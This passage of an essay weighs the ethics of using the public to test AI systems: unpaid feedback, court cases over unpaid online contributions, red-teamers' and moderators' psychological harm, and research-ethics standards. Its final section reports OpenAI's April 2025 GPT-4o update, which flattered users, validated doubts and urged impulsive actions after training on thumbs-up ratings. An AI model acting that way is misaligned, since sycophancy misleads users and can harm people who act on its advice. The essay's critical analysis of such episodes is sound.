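It is also unclear whether testers have agreed to any exchange, especially when they use a feedback button rather than a demo whose purpose is stated. Someone who complains to ChatGPT may not know that OpenAI could use her complaint to develop the next version.

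A third response is to reject the nonworseness claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most specialists in exploitation doubt it. Suppose a man who could clear his own snow instead pays a boy $10 and a girl $5 for the same work. The girl would rather have $5 than nothing, and the man had no duty to hire anyone. It still seems worse to pay her half because she is a girl than to hire nobody. If so, people can acquire duties by entering into a deal, even if they had no duty to make one. In the same way, a developer that chooses to use the public as testers might owe them fair terms that it would not have owed to strangers.

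This example shows that the claim is false as a general rule, but not that unpaid demos are unfair. The man is at fault because he discriminates, and a demo that treats everyone alike doesn't do that. Critics still have to show that paying nothing is unfair, and Wertheimer's test suggests that for most visitors it isn't.

*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that in many standard cases of exploitation the person's consent is morally valid. If valid consent can make an otherwise wrongful act acceptable, then many of these exploitative deals are not wrong. This argument is a better defense of a demo whose visitors understand what the developer wants from them than of a company that mentions its use of feedback only in terms of service that hardly anyone reads.

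*Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (Faraci, 2019) defends the view that an employer can wrongfully exploit a willing worker who benefits from the deal, even though outsiders should not intervene, since that might leave the worker with nothing. On this view, a critic can say that a developer ought to pay its volunteers without asking a government to ban unpaid demos. A ban might lead developers to close the demos and hire a few contractors instead.

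A ban on unpaid testing could instead lead developers to pay testers. Wertheimer pointed out that when one side has a monopoly, forbidding unfair terms may lead it to offer better ones. Whether developers would pay the public or shut it out depends on how much they need its help, and defenders of open testing say they need it badly. If those defenders are right, developers have less reason to threaten to close their demos over a modest payment.

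### Whose complaint is it?

The argument so far has been about one user and one company. But many people who dislike unpaid testing are bothered that a rich company gets a lot of work for nothing. In the example, someone might complain about the $12.50, the lack of pay for the people who contributed most, or the $62,500.

A visitor who complained that she wasn't paid her $12.50 would have a weak case. She spent half an hour on something she presumably found interesting, and she could stop when she liked. Checking her identity and sending the money might cost the developer several dollars. Payment would also attract people who open many accounts and type nonsense into each. A sum this small can matter to someone poor, but that person needs a better source of income than an occasional demo.

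The argument for pay is stronger when someone contributes a lot. Suppose that, besides the 5,000 visitors, one enthusiast spends 40 hours writing careful reports that lead to several fixes. Her time would have cost the developer $1,000. She did it freely and may have enjoyed most of it, but she gave up a week of evenings and the developer got work of professional quality. In her case, both Wertheimer's test and ordinary ideas about fairness favour payment.

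A developer could also divide the whole $62,500 among the 50 people who found something, which would give them $1,250 each. Bug bounties work roughly this way. But the other 4,950 visitors were also useful. If 300 people ask a chatbot about medicines and get sensible answers, the developer has some evidence that this part of the system works. A scheme that pays only for faults gives these people nothing for their time, though the developer would have paid hired testers even for the hours in which they found no faults.

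The complaint about the total is the hardest to assess. If each of the 5,000 exchanges was fair, it is unclear who was wronged by the saving of $62,500. A critic might answer that each exchange is slightly unfair and that the unfairness adds up, but that answer depends on the complaint about $12.50, which is weak.

Structural accounts of exploitation locate the unfairness in the background rules that determine what people can agree to. For the philosopher Maeve McKeown, exploitation is structural when social systems limit the options of disadvantaged groups in ways that benefit more powerful ones. A structural critic of unpaid testing could say that a few companies own the models, the computers and the records of every conversation, so they can set the terms for everyone else. Users can accept those terms or go without, and each acceptance looks fair because the alternative is so poor.

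The economist John Roemer made this kind of account more exact. He asked, roughly, whether a group would be better off if it withdrew from society with a fair share of the assets, and whether the rest would then be worse off. If so, and if the rest dominate the group, then in his view they exploit it. If users could leave with an equal share of the developer's models and computers, they would probably be better off, and the developer would certainly be worse off.

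The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that an equal share is fair. Someone who thinks the developer's owners are entitled to what they built will reject that assumption. The result also applies far beyond testing, because most people would gain from an equal share of almost any rich company, including the supermarket where they shop. So Roemer's account may support a general criticism of how society distributes property, but it gives a developer no particular reason to pay for bug reports.

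Benjamin Ferguson worries about theories that equate exploitation with unfairness. If nearly every transaction is a little unfair to someone, calling one exploitative means very little. He therefore counts an unfair transaction as exploitative only if the person who gains believes, or ought to have believed, that the gain wrongs the other side. A developer that opens a demo to study natural conversation might not meet this condition, but one that replaces its hired testers with volunteers to cut costs, and hears the volunteers object, would find it harder to claim it didn't know this.

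The structural view is more useful for choosing a remedy. Sending everyone $12.50 would leave the developer's control over the system unchanged, along with the public's lack of influence over systems still in development, which Singh and colleagues call a "power asymmetry". A fitting remedy would be a say in development, or common benefits such as published findings. The tax that Bartolo and colleagues propose also fits better than individual payments, since the companies that gain most from the public's work would pay for testing on the public's behalf, and nobody would have to calculate each person's contribution.

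### Does testing count as work?

US courts have considered three disputes in which people said an internet company owed them for unpaid contributions. None involved AI testers, but they indicate what makes courts treat a contribution as work.

In August 2014, Gabriela Rojas-Lozano signed up for a free Gmail account and had to type two distorted words to prove she was human. The first word was the security check. She alleged that the second came from a scanned text that Google's software could not read, and that her answer helped Google transcribe it. She sued over that one word on behalf of everyone who had done the same, arguing that Google had obtained free labor without telling people.

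The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc.* in 2016. Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley wrote that "Google's profit is not Plaintiff's damage." Rojas-Lozano was not an employee, and she had identified no law requiring payment for the few seconds it takes to type a word. She had also received a free email account, and the transcriptions improved other free services such as Google Books. She had not claimed that she would have refused had she known. Her lawyer admitted at the hearing that he had never asked her, and Corley thought it defied common sense that she would have refused.

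Corley's reasoning resembles the nonworseness claim because it compares what Rojas-Lozano got with what she would have had by refusing. It also shows that a complaint about users' total time counts for little in such a case. The suit proposed to represent a nationwide class of users, whose seconds might have added up to a great many hours, but Corley asked what a single user had lost and found no loss.

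A half-hour test is different from a few seconds of typing. Google's lawyers suggested that even an employee might have no claim to pay for periods of about ten minutes or less, citing a Starbucks worker's case over closing duties that was then on appeal. California's Supreme Court later ruled in that case that employers must pay for small amounts of work that regularly occur off the clock. Neither the suggestion nor the ruling makes a demo user an employee. Corley also held that the typing test was neither a good nor a service under the consumer law Rojas-Lozano relied on. *Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs* (2016), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, called this puzzling because goods and services are normally meant to cover everything a business offers, and predicted that other defendants would cite Corley's ruling.

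The *Huffington Post* dispute was about a much larger sum. The news site published work by paid staff and unpaid bloggers, and in 2011 AOL bought it for about $315 million. One unpaid blogger, Jonathan Tasini, had written 216 articles for it, according to Courthouse News. He and four others sued on behalf of the unpaid contributors. They wanted at least $105 million, a third of the sale price, because they said the contributors' writing and promotion had created that much of the site's value.

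The unpaid writers' main claim was unjust enrichment, meaning that someone has kept a benefit that in fairness belongs to another. In their brief, *Tasini v. Huffington Opposition to MTD* (2011), they told the court that no earlier case had settled whether unpaid writers could recover a share of a valuable website they had helped to create. They cited *Tom Sawyer* among their authorities, presumably for the scene in which Tom gets his friends to give him their treasures for the chance to whitewash a fence.

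Judge John Koeltl dismissed the case in March 2012. Balasubramani (2012) explains in *Lawsuit From Huffington Post Unpaid Contributors Gets the Boot* that the site had made clear from the start that it would not pay. Under New York law, a claim of unjust enrichment required some expectation of compensation, according to Midpage's summary, *Tasini v. AOL, Inc* (2012). The bloggers also complained that the site had withheld figures on how many people read their work, but Koeltl held that this did not materially deceive consumers.

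A federal appeals court agreed that December, as Mass Law Blog's *You Want to Blog for Huffpost?* (2012) reports. The judges wrote that the bloggers understood they would receive "compensation only in the form of exposure and promotion" (quoted in The Unruly of Law, 2012). That reasoning would be a serious obstacle to a claim for pay by anyone who tested a demo after reading that the testing was unpaid, however much the developer later earned.

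Ross's *In Search of the Lost Paycheck* (2016) notes that the bloggers' boycott had little practical effect, but that the affair brought public attention to arguments about fair pay for online content. Because the bloggers sued for unjust enrichment and deception, the courts did not decide whether any of them were employees entitled to a minimum wage. Balasubramani, a lawyer, was disappointed that there was no discussion of the law on unpaid internships.

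In May 1999, two AOL volunteers, Brian Williams and Kelly Hallissey, sued the company in Manhattan for back wages. Internet News' *AOL Volunteers Sue For Back Wages* (1999) put the number of volunteers at about 10,000. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Leon Greenberg, thought AOL might owe $20 million, and argued that federal law did not let people work unpaid for a for-profit business, even willingly.

These volunteers, known as community leaders, looked after chat rooms and message boards. *Aol Case*, notes from the Harvard course Technologies and Politics of Control, lists the facts in their favour. They had to complete a three-month training programme, file timecards and work at least four hours a week. AOL gave them free access to its service, which was valuable when customers paid for their time online. PLANSPONSOR's *DOL Will Sit Out AOL Case* reports that some of them began to feel cheated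 as access became cheaper, and that the US Department of Labor would not join the dispute.

Greenberg relied on the Fair Labor Standards Act, which sets the federal minimum wage. Employees cannot give up their rights under the Act, even in a signed agreement. The US Supreme Court had applied it strictly in 1985, in a case about a religious foundation whose "associates" worked for food and shelter and did not consider themselves employees. The Court held that they were employees because they expected something in return, and that it was "immaterial" that they were not paid in cash, as the law firm Troutman explains in *The Potential High Costs of Volunteer Labor* (2013). The justices also feared that if people could waive their wages, pay would fall at competing businesses. The nonworseness argument holds only if outsiders are not harmed in this way.

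In 2006 the Manhattan court ruled that the Act's exemption for volunteers covers public agencies, so AOL, a private for-profit company, could not rely on it. The ruling did not establish that the community leaders were employees, and AOL settled in 2010, reportedly for $15 million, before any court gave a final ruling on that question.

Someone who tries a chatbot for half an hour has little in common with these volunteers. She has no shifts or training, and the developer would not notice if she never came back. But companies also cultivate their keenest users. If a developer gave a group of them free subscriptions, trained them to write reports and expected a certain number each week, its arrangement would be much closer to AOL's programme, and calling them volunteers might not protect it.

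## The case that exposure creates a duty of care

Employers owe their employees reasonable care not to injure them, as well as wages, and some writers on AI testing think the care matters more than the money. Doubling a tester's pay does not help her forget a disturbing picture. On this view, the duty to protect people from such material does not depend on whether or how much they are paid.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that exposure creates a duty of care. It cites one content worker who described the job as "scarring their brain for money". The paper's conclusion is limited to organisations that run red teams and their sponsors, so extending it to the unpaid public takes a further argument.

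### Playing the villain

Pendse and colleagues use the term "interactional labor" for testing in which the tester plays a harmful role and produces disturbing content together with the system. To find out whether a model will write racist propaganda, for example, a tester may have to adopt the outlook and coded language of white supremacists and coax the model into responding the same way. She then records what it produced and how harmful that could be, and repeats the process.

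Proponents of a duty of care argue that exposure alone is dangerous. They cite content moderators who have reported intrusive thoughts, insomnia and depression after reviewing violent or abusive material day after day. It is harder to determine how often such work makes people ill.

They also claim that taking part does more damage than watching, but the evidence for this comes from settings much less like AI testing. Several studies of US veterans found more symptoms of post-traumatic stress among those who had killed someone in war, even after the researchers controlled for each veteran's exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers also have symptoms that researchers link to their part in the killing.

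One explanation is moral injury, the lasting guilt or shame that comes from doing or witnessing something that violates one's own moral code. The psychologist Brett Litz and others applied the term to war veterans in 2009. Gillespie and colleagues quote a tester's suggested motto for red teams: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." A tester who turns out to be good at writing like a child groomer may wonder what that reveals about him. Red-teamers interviewed by Zhang and colleagues felt worse about themselves as they got better at the work.

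The studies of veterans make it plausible that taking part in violence adds something to the effect of watching it, but we can't infer from them how much it adds when the violence consists of typed sentences. A soldier who has killed someone has done something terrible and permanent, whereas a red-teamer has hurt nobody and is usually trying to prevent harm.

Actors are a better comparison because they too only pretend. The researcher Mark Seton, who coined the term "postdramatic stress", described actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees and began to have similar symptoms in daily life. Other actors have had nightmares about traumas that happened only to their characters. Gillespie and colleagues also cite undercover police officers, who break rules for a good cause and sometimes suffer a "loss of self". Most of this evidence is individual cases, so it shows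 that playing a role can affect people after work, but not how often.

### Why it may not help to know that it is a machine

Pendse and colleagues use an experiment in virtual reality to answer the objection that a red-teamer knows she is talking to a computer program.

In 1963 the psychologist Stanley Milgram reported that many volunteers would obey an order to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. Mel Slater and colleagues later repeated the set-up with a virtual woman. Participants gave her shocks of increasing voltage whenever she made a mistake in a word-memory test. They knew she was not real, but they still showed physical signs of stress and behaved as if they were anxious. Participants who communicated with her only through text had weaker reactions, but these were clearly above their resting levels.

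The text version is more relevant to chatbots, and it undermines the idea that people who know the facts can't be distressed. However, stress during a session is much less serious than lasting injury. A horror film also raises the pulse of people who know that the blood is fake, and most of them sleep well enough afterwards.

There is little direct evidence that exposure harms red-teamers. Those interviewed by Zhang and colleagues reported moral injury, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance (being constantly on guard). In January 2024, Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong wrote in the *Boston Globe* about their own red-teaming, including a generated image of a dead face, held up by the hair, that they expected to remember for far too long. Anthropic's early crowdworkers, however, reported feeling positive about their tasks. The papers by Pendse and colleagues and by Gillespie and colleagues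 both rely on the Zhang interviews and the *Globe* essay, and they share an author, Jina Suh of Microsoft Research, so their agreement adds less than that of two independent investigations would.

### From a hazard to a duty

The last part of the argument is moral and legal. Pendse and colleagues cite Article 23 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which calls for "just and favourable conditions of work". They also describe how the Triangle Shirtwaist Factory fire of 1911, which killed many young immigrant women in New York, turned the public against unsafe workplaces. Reformers then won laws requiring employers to find and reduce the dangers of a job. Pendse and colleagues conclude that if distress is a danger of red-teaming, mental health support is as necessary as a firefighter's protective clothing.

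They doubt that any single disaster will do for testers what the fire did for factory workers. Few people like to talk about their mental health, and those on short contracts may risk their income by doing so.

The argument can succeed even if some of its comparisons fail. An employer must guard against a serious risk to some of its staff, even if most of them will be fine. Reports from moderators and red-teamers are enough to establish that such a risk exists. The comparisons with soldiers, actors and virtual-reality participants help explain why red-teaming might be worse than moderation, but the duty would still exist if red-teaming were no worse.

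Most of the remedies Pendse and colleagues suggest also come from other professions. Actors "de-role" after a performance, using routines that remind them who they are, then discuss the experience with others. Red-teamers could do something similar by keeping a separate computer profile for testing. Journalists who handle violent footage treat it like radiation and watch for signs of too large a dose. Pendse and colleagues also want a professional body, modelled on the American actors' union, that could bargain for recovery time and help contractors get health insurance.

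An enthusiast working alone can set up a separate profile, but a debriefing requires other people. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that many testers work remotely or belong to no coordinated team, and suggest online spaces where they could meet. Somebody would still have to set up these spaces and tell testers about them.

### What volunteers are offered

Gillespie and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the history of content moderation. Social media companies discovered that they needed human moderators when users complained and journalists exposed what was appearing on their sites. Many were then slow to respond to the psychological harm moderators suffered, though most of the major platforms now offer mental health support and limit exposure to the worst material. AI companies are also responding to complaints and bad press, but the moderators' experience is already public, so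 these companies would find it hard to claim that nobody could have known about the risk.

Organisers of red-teaming can already reduce the strain by warning people about sensitive content, encouraging breaks and letting testers choose topics they think they can tolerate. Gillespie and colleagues point out that volunteers and crowdworkers get only the support that organisers are willing to provide. Red-teamers employed by a company may have access to its assistance programme, although those who fear for their jobs may not dare to use it.

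At DEF CON in 2023, the organisers expected that some of the models' output might upset people. They had made the event easy for novices to join, and children took part. Therapists were available, but nobody used them. Gillespie and colleagues do not accept this as proof that the event was safe, since people may avoid therapists because of stigma or because they do not recognise that they need help.

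Research on content moderators supports their caution. Some moderators avoided the counsellors their companies provided because they feared that their employer would learn what they said, or that describing the material would traumatise the counsellor. A therapist who is available only during the event also can't help a tester who starts sleeping badly the following week.

None of this shows that anyone at DEF CON was harmed. Most people can probably spend 50 minutes trying to make a chatbot misbehave and feel no worse for it. But the organisers could have found out more by sending participants a short anonymous questionnaire a month later.

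### How moderators came to claim protection

Lawyers for content moderators tested the idea of a duty of care before anyone applied it to red-teamers. The fifth edition of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM-5) includes repeated exposure to traumatic material at work among its criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. Gillespie and colleagues note that moderators have used this criterion to support claims against their employers.

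In September 2018 Selena Scola, who had moderated Facebook content in California through a staffing firm, sued Facebook. She said the work had given her post-traumatic stress disorder and that Facebook had failed to protect its moderators. Others joined the case. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to current and former moderators in four US states. Each would receive at least $1,000, and those with certain diagnoses would receive more. Facebook also agreed to provide better access to counselling and to make the material easier to bear, for example by muting videos by default.

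Facebook settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether it had owed the moderators a duty. People who want to extend the duty can still cite the settlement, because Facebook paid for alleged harm to moderators who were employed by its contractors.

The central question in Kenya is whether it can be made to do so. In May 2022 Daniel Motaung, a South African, sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, and Sama, the outsourcing firm that had hired him to moderate Facebook content in Nairobi. Nothias reports in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that Motaung alleges human trafficking, union busting and inadequate mental health support.

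A larger group, about 185 people according to AP, sued in March 2023 after Sama announced that their jobs would end. Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court summarised their allegations in *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023). One woman said she had applied to be a call-centre agent and learned what the work involved only during training, after she had moved from Ethiopia to Nairobi. She said she had to handle 500 to 1,000 items a day, at an average of no more than a minute each. Another moderator said she stood up and screamed when she first saw a killing on live video. Her managers sent her to a counsellor, but she said the counsellors did little more than nod and listen.

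No trial has tested these sworn statements. Meta responded to earlier allegations about working conditions in Kenya by saying it requires its partners to provide industry-leading conditions, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline.

In an interim ruling for the moderators on June 2, 2023, Justice Byram Ongaya found that moderation was "inherently hazardous" and that Meta was their principal employer, with Sama acting as its agent. He ordered the companies to replace "wellness counselling" with proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care. Pendse and colleagues later asked for something very similar for red-teamers.

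Kenya's Court of Appeal set the order aside on September 20, 2024, in *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024). According to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*, the judges said that Ongaya had in effect written a final judgment at a preliminary stage and had "impermissibly and dangerously delved" into disputed matters. They objected to his deciding these matters before a trial, so their criticism doesn't settle whether he was right about the hazard.

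On the same day, in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), Kenya's Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's attempts to have both lawsuits struck out. Meta had argued that it was a foreign company, did no business in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. The judges held that these were questions of fact that only a full hearing could settle.

Mediation failed in 2023, and by March 2026, when Nothias reviewed the litigation, both cases were free to go to trial. The dispute was still unresolved in mid-November 2026. Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, was calling for compensation and for investigations of the companies. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that, in another suit, 30 former moderators are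 claiming 3.6 billion shillings over trauma and exploitation. After more than four years of litigation, Kenyan moderators have the right to argue that Meta owes them care, but no ruling now in force establishes that it does.

### Users who can close the window

The moderators in Nairobi say they had quotas to meet and families to support, and that many of them would lose the right to stay in Kenya if they lost the job. A person trying out a free chatbot, by contrast, has no employer, decides how much to see, and can stop at any time. Employers have special duties because they control the conditions of work and because workers can't easily refuse a task. It is hard to see why a developer should have the same duties to someone over whom it has no such power.

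The amounts of material differ as well. Paid raters judged about 1 percent of BlenderBot 3's messages inappropriate, and many of those were merely rude. A developer that had to screen every visitor and provide counselling would probably close its demo, which would make almost nobody safer.

Defenders of the duty can reply that the same freedom leaves unpaid testers without the protections that come with a good job. Nobody asks a volunteer whether she has a history that makes some topics risky, or trains her to recognise when she has seen enough. She may have no colleagues who understand what she has been looking at. If she sleeps badly for a month and misses work, the developer will not give her sick pay. Many paid contractors also lack these protections, but that is a reason to extend the protections to contractors as well.

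Users also have only partial control over their exposure. A tester can decide when to stop, but she can't know what an image will look like before the model produces it. Selinger and Leong could have closed the window on the dead face, but only after seeing it.

The objection holds for casual visitors, who were never in much danger. It is much weaker for the few unpaid people who spend night after night looking for the worst a model can produce, in the hope of a prize or a reputation. Their exposure may be closer to a content moderator's than to an ordinary user's. Being able to stop does not remove the duty to warn them, just as we expect a pool's owner to mark the shallow end even though swimmers can get out.

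### Employment, invitation or foreseeability

An employer's duty of care does not cover volunteers, so if some unpaid testers deserve protection, the duty to protect them must rest on something other than employment. Even for paid workers, a company that hires through a contractor can deny being the employer, as Meta does in Kenya. Employment does make the duty definite, since an employer usually knows whom it must protect and a court can order it to pay.

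The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, told the Court of Appeal that a company which assigns and supervises outsourced work cannot escape liability when the work harms someone, and cited one of the court's earlier decisions. The court has not yet ruled on whether this applies to Meta. If she is right, who controls the work matters more than who signed the contract. That reasoning would cover an AI company that writes the instructions for another firm's crowdworkers. It might also cover the organisers of a volunteer event who choose the challenges, but it would hardly protect a demo user who picks her own subjects.

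An invitation can create a duty of care even without this kind of control. Shopkeepers must take reasonable care that customers don't slip on a wet floor, though they neither employ the customers nor tell them where to walk. Someone who asks the public to make a model produce abuse has sent people towards a hazard, whether or not those people are paid.

It is hard to decide what counts as an invitation. Meta made BlenderBot's users promise not to provoke the bot, so taken literally, it invited nobody to see anything nasty. But it expected some users to break the promise, and it trained the next model on what they did. If the duty depended on the wording alone, developers could avoid it by forbidding the behaviour they hoped to learn from. A fair test would also consider how developers use the results.

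The broadest ground for a duty of care is that the harm was foreseeable. In 1932 Britain's highest court held that a manufacturer of ginger beer could owe a duty to a woman who said she had become ill after finding a snail in her bottle. She had no contract with the manufacturer or the seller because a friend had bought the drink, but the manufacturer could foresee that carelessness in its factory might injure whoever drank it. By the same reasoning, a developer should take care not to harm anyone it can foresee its system hurting, including a fifteen-year-old who uses ChatGPT for homework and does not know she is testing it.

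AI companies foresee the risk to testers. OpenAI's published approach to red-teaming recommends mental health resources for them, and Anthropic measured the well-being of its early crowdworkers. But foreseeability alone is a weak basis for a duty of care, because almost everything online will foreseeably upset someone, and few people think a newspaper owes counselling to readers of its war reports. Courts in Britain and the United States have also been more cautious about mental injuries than physical ones, partly because they fear a flood of claims.

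Foreseeability is therefore best treated as a reason for some care, and how much depends on whether the developer invited the exposure and how far it controls the work. A developer that only expects a few users to come across horrible material should give an honest warning and make it easy to stop. One that asks people to search for such material should also prepare them and check on them afterwards. If it sets quotas or decides what they must look at, it has taken on most of an employer's role and should accept the responsibilities of that role. On this scale, a volunteer who spends forty evenings getting a model to describe torture is owed more protection than a well-paid chemist who spends an afternoon checking its answers about solvents.

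## The case that public release is an experiment on people

Critics argue that a company that releases an AI system to learn what harm it does is doing research on human beings. They think AI developers should meet a standard similar to the one for drug trials. Before a hospital's doctors give anyone a new drug, an ethics committee has to approve the trial and each patient has to agree to take part. An AI developer could warn its testers, pay them and look after them, and still decide by itself when to try out a new system and on whom.

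People made this argument about other technologies long before chatbots. In a 1983 textbook, Martin and Schinzinger described engineering as a form of social experimentation. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel quotes a European expert group that worried in 2007 about citizens taking part "in experiments which are not called by name". The description fits AI fairly well, since OpenAI itself defends gradual release by arguing that some lessons come only from real use.

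### The Belmont principles

American standards for research on people grew out of scandals. In the Tuskegee study, researchers watched the course of untreated syphilis in poor black men from the rural South, and withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available. In 1974, two years after the press exposed the study, Congress created a national commission on the ethics of research on people. The commission set out its principles in the Belmont Report of 1979, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps online as *Read the Belmont Report*.

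The commission named three principles. Respect for persons means letting people make their own decisions and protecting those who can't fully do so, such as children. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing likely benefits and minimizing likely harms. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

The release of BlenderBot 3 met these principles reasonably well. Its users were willing adults who faced little risk, and Meta had an argument for needing the public. Meta also didn't pick people who were in no position to refuse. The commission worried about that kind of selection because poor hospital patients had once borne most of the burdens of medical research, while the benefits went mainly to private patients. A closer parallel to that history would be a company that tested risky versions of a model on its free users and gave paying customers the corrected one.

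ChatGPT is harder to defend. The commission thought researchers should generally turn to adults before children, but OpenAI's terms allow users as young as 13, and a change to the product can reach them too.

It is less clear whether the principles apply to products at all. The Belmont Report defines research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A doctor who tries an unusual treatment solely to help a patient is practising medicine, not doing research. BlenderBot 3 was research by this definition, because Meta called it research and published what it learned. An update to ChatGPT is partly a service to customers, but OpenAI also compares versions on live users and draws conclusions. The commission wanted review of any activity with an element of research. Still, conclusions that a company keeps to itself may not count as generalizable knowledge.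 So a small, clearly labelled demo could need ethics review when a change to a product with hundreds of millions of users does not.

In a footnote, the commission declined to make policy on "social experimentation", which it thought might raise different problems, and left the matter to others. The federal rules that followed mostly bind research that the government conducts or funds. In 2012 Facebook altered what nearly 700,000 people saw in their news feeds to find out whether other people's emotions affected their own. When the results appeared in a scientific journal in 2014, the editor noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow those rules. The case for holding AI developers to research standards is therefore mostly moral. It rests on what might happen to people, which doesn't depend on whether the developer plans to publish.

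### What a click-through warning leaves out

The Belmont commission divided informed consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness, and a click-through warning does better on some of these than on others.

Researchers should tell people the purpose of the research, the procedure, the risks and likely benefits, and that they may ask questions or leave. The commission suggested telling them whatever a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know. A volunteer may want to know more than a patient does, because she is taking a risk she doesn't need to take. Meta's notice met part of this standard. But a general warning like the one in ChatGPT's terms doesn't tell someone who wants help with a job application that she is in a group trying out a new version.

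Researchers must also make sure that people have understood, taking more care as the risks grow. The commission thought a short spoken or written test might sometimes be suitable. Ticking a box doesn't show that someone has understood, but a developer could easily ask users two or three questions before a demo, such as whether the bot's statements about real people are reliable.

Demos do best on voluntariness. The commission was concerned about threats, pressure from people in authority and rewards large enough to cloud judgement. Nobody threatens visitors to a demo, and because they are unpaid, excessive rewards are not a concern. But leaving is harder for someone who has come to rely on a chatbot for her work.

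Researchers sometimes have to withhold information because people who know exactly what a study is measuring may behave differently. The commission allowed this if the secrecy was truly necessary, the undisclosed risks were no more than minimal, and the researchers had a plan to explain themselves afterwards where appropriate. It distinguished studies that disclosure would ruin from those where disclosure would only be inconvenient. A developer comparing two versions of a chatbot may have good reason not to tell each user which one she has, but it has much less reason to hide that it runs such comparisons.

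Even a perfect notice could describe only the risks the developer already knew about. If a release is meant to discover unknown harms, nobody can list them beforehand.

### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

Van de Poel thinks informed consent is the wrong test for new technology, partly because the information people would need may not exist. It may also be impossible to identify everyone a technology could affect, and requiring consent from all of them would give each person a veto, however much others stood to gain.

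Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience with it to judge its risks and benefits. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Such technologies present a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, a technology is easy to change but nobody knows what it will do to society. By the time people know, it may be too entrenched to change. Van de Poel thinks prediction can only partly solve this problem, and prefers to introduce technologies gradually, watch what happens and adjust.

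So far he agrees with OpenAI, but he attaches sixteen conditions, which he derives from the principles of medical ethics. The table applies them to BlenderBot 3.

| Condition | BlenderBot 3's public demo |
|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn the risks and benefits remains | Arguable: Meta said research settings could not reproduce real conversations |
| 2. Someone monitors the risks and respects privacy | Partly met: users chose whether to share their chats, but their flags missed most inappropriate messages |
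| 3. The experimenter can and will adapt or stop | Meta could close the site; it kept the demo open after the first bad press |
| 4. Reasonable measures contain the risks | An age limit, a warning and a ban on provocation |
| 5. The experiment grows in deliberate steps | Limited to one country, but open to any adult there |
| 6. The set-up is flexible and avoids lock-in | Met: few people can have depended on the bot |
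| 7. It does not weaken society's ability to cope with surprises | Probably met |
| 8. Social benefits are a reasonable expectation | Met: Meta shared conversations and models with researchers |
| 9. Responsibilities are clear | Meta ran the demo and held nearly all of them |
| 10. The subjects know about the experiment | Users did; people the bot talked about did not |
| 11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve it | Meta made the decision itself |
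| 12. The subjects can influence it | Users could give feedback, but had no say in how the demo ran |
| 13. The subjects can withdraw | Users could; people the bot talked about could not |
| 14. Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or gain particularly | The rules kept out children |
| 15. Hazards and benefits fall fairly | Doubtful for the groups it insulted |
| 16. Harm is reversible, or victims get compensation | Easier for an offended user than for someone falsely accused |

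Van de Poel intended each condition on the list as an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override, not as an item on a checklist. Asking a parliament to vote on a rude chatbot would be excessive, for example, though a regulator answerable to parliament could set rules for whole classes of release. Meta's demo meets most of the conditions that limit harm to users, but does much worse on those that would give anyone outside the company a say.

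### ChatGPT's flattering update

A product update in April 2025 is a harder test than a labelled demo. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users a new version of GPT-4o, the model they were already using. It turned out to be sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

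OpenAI had tested the update in several ways. Automated tests of skills such as maths, coding and conversation generally had good results. Safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, and also covered questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions to different people and compares their ratings and behaviour, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

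Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Their testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. None of the tests used to approve launches measured it. OpenAI chose to rely on the good quantitative results over the experts' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), who writes a blog about AI, thought that overruling the experts on this basis was the biggest mistake.

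The users' approval was misleading because people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal when it trained the model. It believed that the combination of this and other changes had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. So the ratings that users gave for free probably helped to make the model sycophantic.

After the release, users complained that the model had become "overly obsequious", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI agreed that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Its longer account gave no estimate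 of how many had acted on the model's bad advice.

OpenAI did well on van de Poel's conditions for monitoring and stopping an experiment. Few medical trials could reverse a treatment for everyone in a day. OpenAI did badly on the condition that experimenters first try other reasonable ways of learning. The public did not need to be the first to find this fault, because the company knew about the risk and could have written a test for it before release, as it did afterwards.

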